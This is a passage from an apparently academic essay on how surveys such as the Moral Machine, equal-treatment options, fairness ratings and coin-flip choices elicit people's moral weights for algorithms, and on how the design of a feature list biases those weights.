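With a fixed list, researchers can weigh many factors against each other. Most earlier surveys covered one factor, or a simple combination of two or three. If one survey shows that people prefer to save the young and another shows that they prefer to save pedestrians who obey the law, we still don't know what they would do about a young jaywalker. The Moral Machine varied all nine factors together and collected enough answers to measure the effect of each one precisely. For age, the standard error is 0.0008 and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.488 to 0.492.

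The crashes in a large survey also have to be simple. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, a later article quoted by Mind Matters (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue that realistic crashes would make it hard to separate the effects of different factors. Mind Matters replies that the difficulty of the real problem does not justify using a fictional one. Awad argues more convincingly in his thesis that we learn little about other crashes by asking about one realistic crash, whereas a general principle could apply to situations nobody foresaw.

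Using the same list everywhere also lets researchers compare countries. Awad and colleagues reduced each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents to nine numbers. They then grouped countries with similar numbers, which produced three clusters they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America. Visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare jaywalkers, and those from more unequal countries had a stronger preference for sparing executives over homeless people.

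An open list would make this harder, because someone would first have to decide which features named in different countries were the same.

The people who answered weren't a random sample of any country. News of the site spread by word of mouth and through popular YouTubers. According to Scientific American, men outnumbered women three to one among those who filled in the optional questionnaire, and the most common age in that group was 18. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the census, only the preference for pedestrians changed much. None of the six personal characteristics they examined, such as gender, income or religiosity, reversed a preference. For example, men and women both favoured women, though women did so more strongly. These checks make it less likely that the main results just reflect who visited the site, but they can't rule out that people who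 enjoy such games differ from others of the same age and income.

Awad and colleagues also give policymakers a practical reason to consider public opinion. Self-driving cars will succeed only if people are willing to buy them and share the road with them. Since visitors so strongly favoured children, a government that gives children no special protection will have to explain its decision and will face a backlash when a car sacrifices a child. This argument doesn't assume that the public is right. A government might have excellent reasons to ignore age, as German guidelines do, and still benefit from knowing that many people will object.

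I think anger after a child's death is easy to predict without a survey, but the relative strength of the preferences is less obvious.

Visitors cared surprisingly little whether the car swerved. It is unclear how well their clicks predict a backlash. Shariff told Scientific American that nobody knows how choices in an online game translate into behaviour. In the earlier manuscript, Awad and colleagues also said that preferences might change once self-driving cars had killed real people, whose names and faces the public would know.

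### What the answers leave open

As in the kidney study, a feature's effect on people's choices doesn't prove that it ought to count. In a typical crash scenario testing gender, a female doctor is on one side and a male doctor is on the other. Visitors who think gender shouldn't affect who lives still have to choose between them, a restriction critics have objected to.

Awad and colleagues point out that visitors could follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight. A visitor might do this because she thinks personal features shouldn't count. Her answers would bring the estimates for gender and fitness closer to zero, but they would also register as a preference for inaction, which she may not have meant.

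The answers also don't show that these nine factors are the right ones. The best evidence is that criminals ranked near the bottom and pregnant women near the top, although neither being a criminal nor being pregnant is among the nine factors. We know this only because the team added extra characters to make the pictures more varied. A person in a wheelchair might have had just as large an effect, but there was no such character.

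As with waiting time in the kidney study, collecting more answers wouldn't reveal the effect of a factor that wasn't in the questions. Age has the third-largest effect of the nine factors, but nobody can say where it would rank if the list also included disability or having young children.

The most important omission may be the one in Rahwan's notes, risks between zero and 100%. Real cars mostly face risks like these. As Awad says in his thesis, any complicated manoeuvre slightly changes the chances of harm to passengers, pedestrians and other drivers. Because every risk in the Moral Machine is either zero or 100%, it doesn't show whether people would accept a small risk to a child to avoid a large risk to an older adult.

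Aimee van Wynsberghe, who studies the ethics of technology, told Scientific American that this was a "fatal shortcoming". The philosopher Patrick Lin disagreed, saying that most scientific experiments are contrived but can still be useful. Scenarios with guaranteed outcomes can show whether age affects people's choices at all, but they are a poor basis for deciding how much age should count against a difference in risk.

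Lin's own example shows how an omitted factor can change a decision. A car must hit one of two cyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The cyclist with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises deaths should hit that one. But this would punish people for being careful and could discourage them from wearing helmets. To learn what the public thinks about this, researchers would have to include both helmets and the odds of survival.

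### From survey answers to a voting system

Noothigattu and colleagues trained the voting system described earlier on Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people, which makes the survey's omissions more serious. Someone reading the survey results can remember that it never asked about helmets, but the voting system cannot represent helmets, so it would treat Lin's two cyclists as identical if they were otherwise alike. The later system that fits one model per country has the same limitation, because it changes the voters but adds no new features.

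In the supplement, Awad and colleagues say they aren't suggesting that cars should discriminate on the basis of any of the site's categories. But a model trained to predict visitors' choices will give weight to gender, fitness and social status if those choices depended on them, unless somebody removes those features.

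## Letting people say that a feature should not count

A Moral Machine visitor who thought gender should never affect who lives had no way to say so. The best she could do was save the women in one of her two crashes comparing women with men, and the men in the other, so that her answers cancelled out. That would pull the estimate for gender slightly towards zero, but her answers would look the same as those of a visitor who wasn't paying attention.

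She wants the algorithm to ignore gender whatever else is true of the crash. This is a veto, which differs from a low weight because a low weight would still let gender break a tie.

### Adding an equal-treatment option

Bigman and Gray tested what happens when people can say that a feature should not count. In their first study, they asked British and American adults how cars should be programmed, one feature at a time. A random half of the sample (1,129 people) had to choose which of two groups the car should save and which it should kill, such as children and elderly people. The other 1,223 could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

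Among people who had to choose whom to save, answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, with 87.7% saving women over men. Among those who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% chose it for men and women, and about 80% chose it for children and elderly people. It was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. Each person was randomly assigned one version, so the extra option almost certainly explains the difference.

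These figures also show how people answer when they can't veto a feature. If everyone who wanted equal treatment had picked at random when forced to choose, women would have won at most about 51% of the votes (half of the 97.9%, plus the other 2.1%). They won 87.7%, so most people who wanted cars to ignore gender must have leaned towards women when they had to choose. A forced choice can therefore show a clear preference that hardly anybody wants a car to act on.

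The lean may be weaker in the Moral Machine. The options in Bigman and Gray's question differed only in gender, so participants had no other basis for choosing, whereas a Moral Machine visitor could decide based on who was crossing legally or whether the car had to swerve.

Some participants may also have chosen "treat equally" because it sounds good. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray replaced it with an option that said the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who were obeying the law over people who weren't. This exception suggests that participants weren't just choosing the nicest-sounding answer every time, which makes the other results more believable.

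In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One made decisions based on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car won 89.9% of the votes. The result is weak evidence about any single feature, because participants had to accept or reject the personal features together. A participant who wanted to protect children but found it offensive to rank people by status would probably have chosen the first car.

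### The Moral Machine team's reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object first to the wording of Bigman and Gray's original question, which uses the word "kill" in the first two options but not in the third. They point out that an equally accurate third option would say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also note that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions when Bigman and Gray changed the wording for their second study.

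Wording probably affects how many people choose equality, but the comparison doesn't show by how much. The first study used samples from Britain and the United States that roughly matched each country's population, while the second used Americans from Mechanical Turk. Some of the fall in support for equality may therefore come from the change of participants. For gender, support fell by only about five points and stayed above 90%. Neither team reports testing the "indiscriminately kill" version.

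Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who thought a car should ignore age could have ignored it themselves. If millions had done so, age would have come last among the nine factors instead of third. This assumes that people who would veto a feature also manage to disregard it when making their own choices, but the gender results above suggest that many don't.

The best evidence from Awad and colleagues comes from a previously unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After the 13 crashes, visitors could open a page with one slider for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors could put it in the middle to value both equally. Awad and colleagues report the final positions for 585,531 people, and say that only social status shows a clear gap between people's choices in the crashes and their slider settings.

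| Feature | Choices between crashes | Most common answer with an equal-treatment option | Most common slider answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Save more people (strong) | Save more people | Save more people |
| Age | Save the young (strong) | Treat equally | Save the young |
| Law | Save legal crossers (moderate) | Treat equally, but save the law-abiding after rewording | Save legal crossers |
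| Social status | Save higher status (weaker but clear) | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Fitness | Save the fit (weaker but clear) | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Gender | Save women (weaker but clear) | Treat equally | Treat equally |

Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's own preference, based on the crashes she had just judged, rather than in the middle. More than 99% of visitors moved at least one slider, but the number who moved any particular slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496. About two-thirds of visitors left the least-used slider where the website had put it, so their "stated" preference on that slider was just the estimate from their forced choices.

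Awad and colleagues therefore also looked only at people who had moved the relevant slider, and found the same pattern. This test is better, but it leaves out anyone who saw the estimate and agreed with it. People who moved a slider may also have stopped too close to where it started. The starting positions make people's slider settings more likely to agree with their choices in the crashes, so the agreement on age is weaker evidence than it looks. The gap on status is stronger evidence, because people had to drag the slider away from their own apparent preference.

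Awad and colleagues count gender and fitness as cases of agreement because both had fairly small effects in the crashes and the most common slider answer was equality. But a car programmed to slightly favor women would behave differently from one programmed to ignore gender. If the question is whether a feature should count at all, then status is not the only gap, and the slider answers support Bigman and Gray on status, fitness and gender. The main disagreement is about age, with a smaller one about obeying the law.

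It is hard to say who is right about age. Awad and colleagues suggest that the two methods may reveal different parts of preferences that people haven't yet made consistent. A person can sincerely believe that every life has equal value and still feel that a child should come first. Until somebody points out the conflict, she may have no settled view for a survey to find.

Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean that people want to share the road with racist cars. Researchers using forced choices therefore have good reason to leave race out, as Freedman and colleagues did, but then their surveys can't record that people think race should not count, which is probably the veto they would express most firmly.

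### Rating features one at a time

A more direct approach is to name a feature and ask whether an algorithm may use it. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, did this for COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. They told 576 Americans that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using such a program to help decide who could be released on bail. For each of ten features from the tool's questionnaire, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that it was fair to use. These are the answers of the 196 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk, leaving out neutral ratings:

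| Feature of the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
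| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Most participants would veto five of the ten features. A survey firm recruited the other 380 people to resemble the American population. They put the features in a similar order but agreed with each other less.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also wanted to know why people object to a feature. They proposed eight considerations: whether the feature is relevant, whether it can be measured reliably, whether it is private, whether the person chose it, whether it causes reoffending, whether using it creates a vicious circle, and two that concern discrimination. In a pilot survey, participants picked their reasons from this list. Relevance appeared in 74% of answers, and reliability and causing reoffending each appeared in over 40%.

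The kidney study's "ought not" counts don't distinguish between such reasons. Someone may accept that a defendant's drug use as a teenager predicts reoffending and still object to using that information because it is private.

Fewer than 3% of the pilot participants chose "Other" as a reason. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues take this as a sign that their list covers nearly everything, but a participant who sees eight respectable reasons can usually find one that fits well enough and has little cause to write in another.

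In the main survey, participants rated each feature on all eight considerations and on fairness. Using the eight ratings, a single statistical model correctly predicted whether someone would call a feature fair 87 or 88% of the time, depending on the sample. Participants disagreed a lot about the eight ratings, especially about what causes what. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people mostly share their moral reasoning and disagree about facts. If so, better data could settle some disputes about which features to use.

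A less hopeful explanation is that participants who already dislike using school grades call them irrelevant and unreliable to fit that opinion. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues checked for this by asking another group about the eight considerations without mentioning fairness, and the spread of answers was nearly the same. So the fairness question didn't distort the ratings much. But people in the second group could still have had their own opinions about whether judges should see school grades, and rated the grades to fit them.

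Race and gender weren't among the ten features, so the survey can't show how many people would veto them. It also can't show how much people think a permitted feature should count, such as whether current charges should matter more than past crimes, both of which nearly everyone accepts. And it can't show whether someone who objects to using neighbourhood safety would still object if dropping it made the predictions much less accurate.

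These vetoes may not hold in other countries or for other kinds of decisions, either. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of 39 studies, found that 23 were run in the United States alone and 11 were about criminal justice. People who don't want a judge to know about a defendant's brother might not mind a doctor asking about family illness.

### Choosing which features to protect

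Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, worked individually with 30 people who had no training in AI, using a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks from 20 features. Participants chose the features that mattered most for judging whether the model's results were fair, then picked a test of fairness for each. This is similar to asking which features should not count, but not quite the same.

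Protecting gender in this sense means checking that women and men get fair results. Suppose a lender's model doesn't use gender but gives part-time workers lower scores, and more women than men work part-time. The model meets a veto on gender, but its results may still be worse for women. To correct them, the lender might even have to take gender into account, which a veto would forbid.

Luo and colleagues left out four participants who judged fairness by whether the model used the right information about ability to repay. They also set aside some answers from three others who wanted features such as gender kept out of the model. These exclusions make sense in a study of results, but they removed the answers closest to a veto on a feature.

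The remaining 26 people chose about six features each. Gender and being a foreign worker got 21 votes each, age got 20, dependents got 12 and the purpose of the loan got 10. Fifteen people chose the applicant's telephone entry, and one called using it "nonsense". Only the amount of the loan got no votes, apparently because participants thought it a reasonable basis for the decision.

The votes for the telephone entry show an advantage of a fixed list. Few people would think of telephones if a researcher simply asked what a lender should ignore.

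The test that participants picked most often, in 31 of their 128 feature-test pairs, comes close to a veto on a feature. It changes only that feature in an applicant's file and checks whether the rating changes. A model passes perfectly only if the feature never affects its ratings. Six people chose this test for the telephone entry and five for age, and on average they would accept a deviation of only about 5 or 6%. Other participants wanted equally creditworthy people in different groups to have the same chance of a good rating, which is a demand about results. This difference between participants is visible only in their choice of test, because the list of protected features doesn't record it.

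Ten of the 26 participants changed the order of their features during a session of nearly two hours, though most of them moved only one feature. These changes suggest that answers people give in a few seconds may not be their final view.

### Flipping a coin

Another approach is to keep the comparison between two patients but let participants avoid choosing. Zilberstein and colleagues do this with the option "too close to call". In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) let participants flip a coin to decide which patient gets a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents.

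In the first study, 62 people answered 15 questions with the coin available, and 60 answered the same questions without it. The group with the coin flipped it for 275 of their 930 answers, or about 30%. In the rest, they chose the more popular patient in each pair 581 times and the less popular one 74 times. The group without the coin chose the more popular patient 751 times and the less popular one 149 times.

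| How to count the answers | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Coin available, leaving out coin flips | 89% |
| Forced choice | 83% |
| Coin available, giving each patient half of every flip | 77% |

The first two rows should match if people who flip a coin have the same preferences as everyone else, and the last two should match if they have no preference and choose at random when forced. McElfresh and colleagues reject both hypotheses. Assuming the two groups had similar views, about 71% of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient if people had been forced to choose. As with gender in Bigman and Gray's study, people who would rather not decide still tend to favor one option when they have to choose.

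Their clearest example involves two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants who must choose between them overwhelmingly pick the patient who has three, because they have no other basis for choosing, but most flip a coin if given that option. As in Kamm's sore throat case, the difference may be real but seems too small to decide who lives.

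The simplest of McElfresh and colleagues' models assumes that people flip a coin when two patients seem nearly equal. Let $d$ be the difference between the patients' utilities and $\lambda$ a number for how willing the person is to flip. Then

$$P(\text{coin flip}) = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda} + e^{d} + e^{-d}}$$

Suppose that $d$ is 1.1 for one person when two patients differ by one drink a week, and that her $\lambda$ is 1.5. If she cannot choose a coin flip, she picks the lighter drinker 90% of the time. If she can, she chooses the flip 57% of the time and the lighter drinker 38% of the time. With a larger gap in drinking, where $d$ is 4, she chooses the flip only 8% of the time. The same person can therefore seem almost certain or mostly undecided about a difference of one drink, depending on which answers she is allowed to give.

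People also flip coins for other reasons. They may find both patients too deserving to turn either away, or neither deserving enough. They may be torn because each patient is better in some way, or they may not want to play God. McElfresh and colleagues fitted models of several of these reasons to a second survey of 40 questions per person. Of the 106 participants who flipped at least once, "too similar" fitted best for 29 and "both deserving" for 22. A flexible neural network, which doesn't explain anyone's choices, fitted best for another 30. Twenty answers per person are very few for choosing between models, so these counts are rough, but they make it unlikely that people always flip for the same reason.

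A coin flip is also a response to only one pair of patients, whereas a veto applies to every pair. Someone who flips a coin between a patient who has three drinks and one who has four may still think that heavy drinking should count. To detect a veto, researchers would need to present pairs that differ only in drinking, including some with a very large gap, and see whether the person keeps flipping.

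In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave similar questions to nine language models. The models rarely chose to flip a coin, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, did so less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", but made little difference overall. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The reworded options could be more useful in surveys of people, since they would show why someone is declining to choose.

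Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller models on the answers from the second kidney survey. None had flipped a coin before the training. Afterwards they did so fairly often, but over 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors may be because people are inconsistent about when they flip. Still, anyone who used such a model in place of survey participants would get a plausible number of refusals to choose, but mostly in the wrong cases.

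### What each format can detect

The next table shows how four people might answer questions about a patient's drinking. The two patients in each pair differ only in how many drinks they have a week.

| Participant's view | 3 or 4 drinks, forced | 3 or 4 drinks, coin allowed | 3 or 35 drinks, coin allowed | Is it fair to use drinking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every drink counts | 3 drinks | 3 drinks | 3 drinks | Yes |
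| Only large differences count | Probably 3 drinks | Coin | 3 drinks | Yes |
| Drinking should never count | Probably 3 drinks | Coin | Coin | No |
| Drinking may count, but she won't choose who lives | Probably 3 drinks | Coin | Coin | Yes |

All four people look alike under the forced choice. Adding the option to flip a coin separates the first person from the others, and the pair with the large gap separates the second. The last two choose the coin every time, and only the direct question shows that one rejects drinking as a factor while the other refuses to decide. But the first two answer the direct question the same way, even though algorithms that followed them would often make different decisions.

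An equal-treatment option like Bigman and Gray's is much like asking people directly whether a feature should count, because both concern a general policy and one feature at a time. It can show that people think a feature should be ignored, but it doesn't measure how much a feature should count relative to others, which the Moral Machine's comparisons were meant to measure.

Researchers can ask participants both which attributes a decision rule may use and which of two people should get the better decision. The instructions in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019), another study of predicting crime, raise the first question and ask participants to answer the second by comparing the two people's attributes. If a participant says that a rule must not use age but consistently favours younger defendants, her answers conflict,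 and researchers can ask her which one she wants the algorithm to follow.

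## How the list of features changes the weights

A participant who can reject a feature still answers questions about features, levels and scenarios that somebody else chose. Changing any of these can change the weights a study reports, even if nobody's moral views have changed.

### Guessing what the question leaves out

Suppose a participant cares about only one thing when deciding who gets a kidney, which is how many years of life each patient would gain. Each year adds 0.05 to a patient's utility. The survey shows her a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old and tells her nothing else, so she guesses that the younger patient would gain 40 years and the older one 10. In the logit model behind most of these studies, she chooses the younger patient with probability

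$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.05\,(40 - 10)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.5}} \approx 0.82$$

If the survey also shows that both patients would gain 20 years, she has no reason to prefer either and picks each half the time. So age gets a large weight in one survey and none in the other.

The age-only survey predicts her choices well as long as the patients are like the ones she imagined. But if the choice is between a 30-year-old who would gain 5 years and a 70-year-old who would gain 15, an algorithm using the survey's weight for age will still put her chance of choosing the younger patient at 82%, when it is really 38%.

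Political scientists have studied this problem in survey experiments. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a question "information equivalent" if changing the stated feature doesn't change people's beliefs about the background features. They expected this condition to fail often, because a sensible person who learns one fact also revises her beliefs about whatever usually goes with it.

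Researchers asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and varied at random whether the description called it a democracy. They then asked what people believed about ten other things, such as the country's wealth, religion and trade with the United States. These questions were about the country as it had been ten years earlier, so that people wouldn't treat the answers as results of democracy. In the most basic version, the two groups differed in their average beliefs about all ten. People who read that the country was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly Christian and an American ally. Asking people to think of the situation as a general one didn't prevent these differences.

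These guesses made little difference to the main result. In every version of the experiment, people were less willing to attack a democracy. An effect can therefore persist even when people infer a lot, but a researcher can't tell from the choices alone whether it has.

Another experiment shows how much inference can affect people's choices. The political scientist Erik Peterson asked 1,059 Americans to choose between candidates. He always showed each candidate's party, and randomly varied how many of nine other features people saw and which ones. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai reanalysed his data in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (2022). When each of the other features appeared only 20% of the time, sharing the participant's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 62 percentage points. When each appeared 80% of the time, the effect fell to about 38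 points.

Two features, the candidates' positions on abortion and government spending, accounted for most of the drop in party's weight. It seems that people had been using party to guess those positions. Showing a candidate's age made little difference, which suggests that the drop didn't happen simply because people had more to read.

People may also misjudge how strongly a proxy is linked to what they care about. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, describe a 1987 experiment on pollution control in which participants gave too much weight to emission levels relative to the illness they caused. In the kidney example, suppose the participant assumes the younger patient would gain 40 years, but the true figure is 25. The gap between the patients is then 15 years, not 30, and she has given age twice the weight her own values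 support.

### Stating the missing fact

The obvious remedy is to tell participants what they would otherwise guess. Freedman and colleagues told them that both patients had joined the waiting list at the same time, but not how long either patient would live after the transplant.

Stating a fact mostly corrects beliefs about that fact and closely related ones. When Dafoe and colleagues described the country's trade, alliances and military strength, differences in beliefs about trade and alliances shrank but didn't disappear, and differences in beliefs about region, wealth, religion, race and oil stayed large. In an experiment on welfare applicants named Emily or Latoya, they similarly found that adding an assessment of the applicant as a worker made beliefs about the two women more alike, but not beliefs about how poor their childhoods had been or whether they would soon have another child,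 which still differed.

A badly chosen fact can make the problem worse. Dafoe and colleagues point out that placing the imaginary country in the Middle East would make people's guesses about its religion depend even more on whether it was a democracy. The next table uses invented guesses to show how this could happen with the kidney patients. The percentages follow from the formula above.

| What the survey says about both patients | Years she expects the younger to gain | Years she expects the older to gain | Chance that she chooses the younger |
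|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except their ages | 40 | 10 | 82% |
| Both are otherwise healthy | 35 | 15 | 73% |
| Both have smoked since they were 18 | 38 | 4 | 85% |
| Both would gain 20 years | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The smoking detail widens the gap between the years a respondent expects each patient to gain, even though the detail is the same for both, because the older patient has smoked for 52 years and the younger for 12.

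Even the last row has drawbacks. A participant may wonder why a 30-year-old would gain only 20 years and conclude that he has some other serious illness, which might make her feel sorrier for him. If she were told instead that a 70-year-old would gain 40 years, she would find that hard to believe. Each extra fact also makes the profile longer, and some combinations of facts describe people who are very rare.

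Dafoe and colleagues had more success with a story in which chance decides the feature. An officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. The army takes over if the president dies, and the democracy survives otherwise. Because luck settled the outcome, readers can infer little from it about the country's religion or wealth, and the differences in beliefs shrank a great deal. But the results then apply mainly to countries where an assassination could end democracy.

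Participants in a kidney survey might suspect that a patient who has waited longer is sicker. To discourage that guess, the survey could say that a clerical error delayed the other patient's registration by two years. It's much harder to think of a similar explanation for why one patient is 70 and another is 30. For age, researchers probably have to state the facts and accept some guessing.

Researchers can also measure how much participants' guesses about missing facts affect the weights. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes designs that give some participants a fact and withhold it from others. In the kidney example, if age had a large effect among people who saw only the ages and no effect among those who also saw the years to be gained, researchers would know that age had been a proxy for those years. These designs require more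 participants, and researchers have to suspect beforehand which fact participants are guessing.

An easier method is to ask each participant how many years she thinks each patient would gain. According to *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026), most experiments that compare profiles don't collect such beliefs, perhaps because researchers worry that the question would affect people's choices. The worry is reasonable, since a participant who has just estimated life expectancy will probably have it in mind when she chooses. Dafoe and colleagues asked their questions in random order and found that the order had no important effect, but this was a single survey about one country's weapons.

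### The mix of scenarios

The weights depend on what participants infer about each profile. They also depend on which profiles participants compare, even when everyone knows all the relevant facts.

Suppose someone judging car crashes always saves the larger group, or the younger one if the groups are the same size. Two researchers show her crashes in which the younger group is as likely to be the larger one as the smaller one. One researcher makes the groups the same size in half of the crashes, and the other in only a tenth.

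| | Half of crashes have equal groups | A tenth of crashes have equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Younger group spared when groups are equal | 100% | 100% |
| Younger group spared when groups are unequal | 50% | 50% |
| Younger group spared overall | 75% | 55% |
| Older group spared overall | 25% | 45% |
| AMCE for age | 0.50 | 0.10 |

If $s$ is the share of crashes with equal groups, she spares the younger group with probability $s + (1-s)/2$ and the older with probability $(1-s)/2$. The difference, $s$, is her AMCE, the average effect that Awad and colleagues report for each factor. Because the researcher chose $s$, her AMCE reflects the survey's design more than her preferences.

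In the Moral Machine's age crashes, the two groups always had the same number of characters. Someone who favors the young only when the numbers are equal would therefore have spared the younger group every time, and her average marginal component effect (AMCE) for age would have been 1. The published figure of 0.49 measures the effect of age when numbers are equal, so it doesn't by itself show how often visitors would have saved one child over two pensioners.

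The mix also has large effects in real surveys. De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 1,583 people each chose one candidate from each of ten pairs of American political candidates. The candidates had 13 features, and the software picked each feature's possible values with equal probability. As a result, two-thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights, compared with three of the 296 real Republican legislators they checked.

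With the original mix of features, being a woman made almost no difference to a candidate for Congress (−0.09 percentage points). De la Cuesta and colleagues then estimated the effect for candidates who resembled real members of Congress. Women gained 5.69 points if their other features matched those of Democratic legislators, and lost 1.98 points if they matched those of Republicans. The new figures come from a statistical model of the old survey answers, so they depend on that model being about right.

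In the same data, changing the mix hardly affected the results for presidential candidates, because being a woman lowered a candidate's chances by about the same amount whatever her other features were. A different mix changes the AMCE only if a feature's effect depends on the other features, as it does for somebody who uses age only to break ties.

Logit weights don't depend on the mix if people add up features as the linear utility assumes. The mix then affects only how precisely researchers can estimate the weights. If people instead use rules such as "numbers first, then age", the fitted weights can shift with the mix as well.

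A more realistic mix of patients can make a feature look more important. Suppose a participant in the kidney study chooses the lighter drinker and uses age only when both patients drink the same amount. Of the 28 pairs, 16 contain one younger and one older patient. In eight of those 16, both patients drink the same amount, so her AMCE for age is 0.5. On a real waiting list, very few patients would have five drinks a day. If 5% did, regardless of age, two patients would match on drinking about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), and her AMCE for age would be about 0.9.

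For an algorithm, the sensible mix of feature levels is usually the one it will face in practice. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest building that mix into the survey, but 88% of the political science articles they reviewed had made all levels equally likely. Researchers can reweight the answers afterwards, but this wastes information and makes the estimates less precise. For Democratic women running for either office, reweighting gave an estimated gain of 2.84 points, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 5.87. A simulated survey that used the realistic mix from the start gave an estimate of 2.64 points, with a 95% interval from 1.53 to 3.74.

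Realistic mixes have drawbacks too. They require data on how often the features occur together. A food rescue service has this data for past donations, but nobody has it for a self-driving car's moral dilemmas. Rare cases hardly appear in the survey, although they may be the ones where people most want a say. And if nearly every poor neighbourhood is also far from the donors, a realistic survey can't easily separate the weights of poverty and distance. De la Cuesta and colleagues propose a compromise in which the values of the feature of most interest appear equally often and the other features follow the realistic mix.

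### The size of the differences

In the kidney study, "general health" meant skin cancer in remission, which multiplied a patient's score by 0.291, making health the least important of the three features. Most participants would probably have seen little point in giving a kidney to a patient with terminal cancer. If a terminal diagnosis had multiplied the score by, say, 0.05, health would have been the most important feature, ahead of age (0.089) and heavy drinking (0.132).

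Age could also have ranked last if the two patients had been closer in age. If its effect is spread evenly over the 40 years between them, then for patients of 45 and 55, a quarter of that gap, being older would multiply the score by $0.089^{1/4}$, or about 0.55. Both heavy drinking and cancer in remission would then count for more than age. A claim such as "people care most about age" should therefore include the ages compared.

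A feature with a wider range should get a larger weight, as with the driving times in the food study, so the participants have done nothing wrong so far. But people who state their weights directly don't adjust them enough when the range changes.

In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, participants adjusted their weights less than the theory requires under both methods tested. The bias was smaller when researchers estimated the weights by regression than when participants compared the importance of features directly. This gives some reason to prefer estimated weights, though they are still biased.

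Kilov and colleagues' participants divided 100 points among features they had named themselves. Those points would be especially hard to use in an algorithm because they don't specify how large a difference in each feature they cover. Forty points for "dependents" could mean one teenager or five small children. When Lee and colleagues' participants wrote their own rules, they could instead give points to particular levels of a feature, such as a drive of under 20 minutes, so they had to think about how large a difference each score covered.

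Marttunen and colleagues report that showing people the range explicitly and teaching them about the bias both help. In a survey of choices, researchers can also include more levels, such as patients aged 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. That would show whether each decade matters equally, but it would increase the kidney study's profiles from eight to 20 and its pairs from 28 to 190, which is more than any participant would want to answer.

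Weights can also depend on which feature researchers compare the others against. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) asked 336 people questions about choosing an apartment, such as how much of one feature would make up for a loss in another. The weights could differ depending on whether the questions were built around a person's most important feature or their least important one. Using both reduced the bias but requires more questions.

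### Dividing one concern into several features

A list of features can describe need with one feature or with three. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives described with three, four, five or six attributes in total. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail, an effect known as the splitting bias. The bias was somewhat weaker with methods that derived weights from judgments of whole options than with methods that asked about each attribute separately.

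*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* suggests that the list affects the weights because people start by giving every feature the same weight, then adjust too little towards what they really think.

The food donation list, for example, has eight features, and three of them (income, poverty and food access) measure need. Suppose a volunteer thinks need should get 20 of 100 points in total, but she starts from an even split across the eight features and moves only halfway to her real view.

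| | Three measures of need, eight features in all | One measure of need, six features in all |
|---|---|---|
| Points for need in an even split | 37.5 | 16.7 |
| Points she thinks need should have | 20 | 20 |
| Points she gives after moving halfway | 28.8 | 18.3 |

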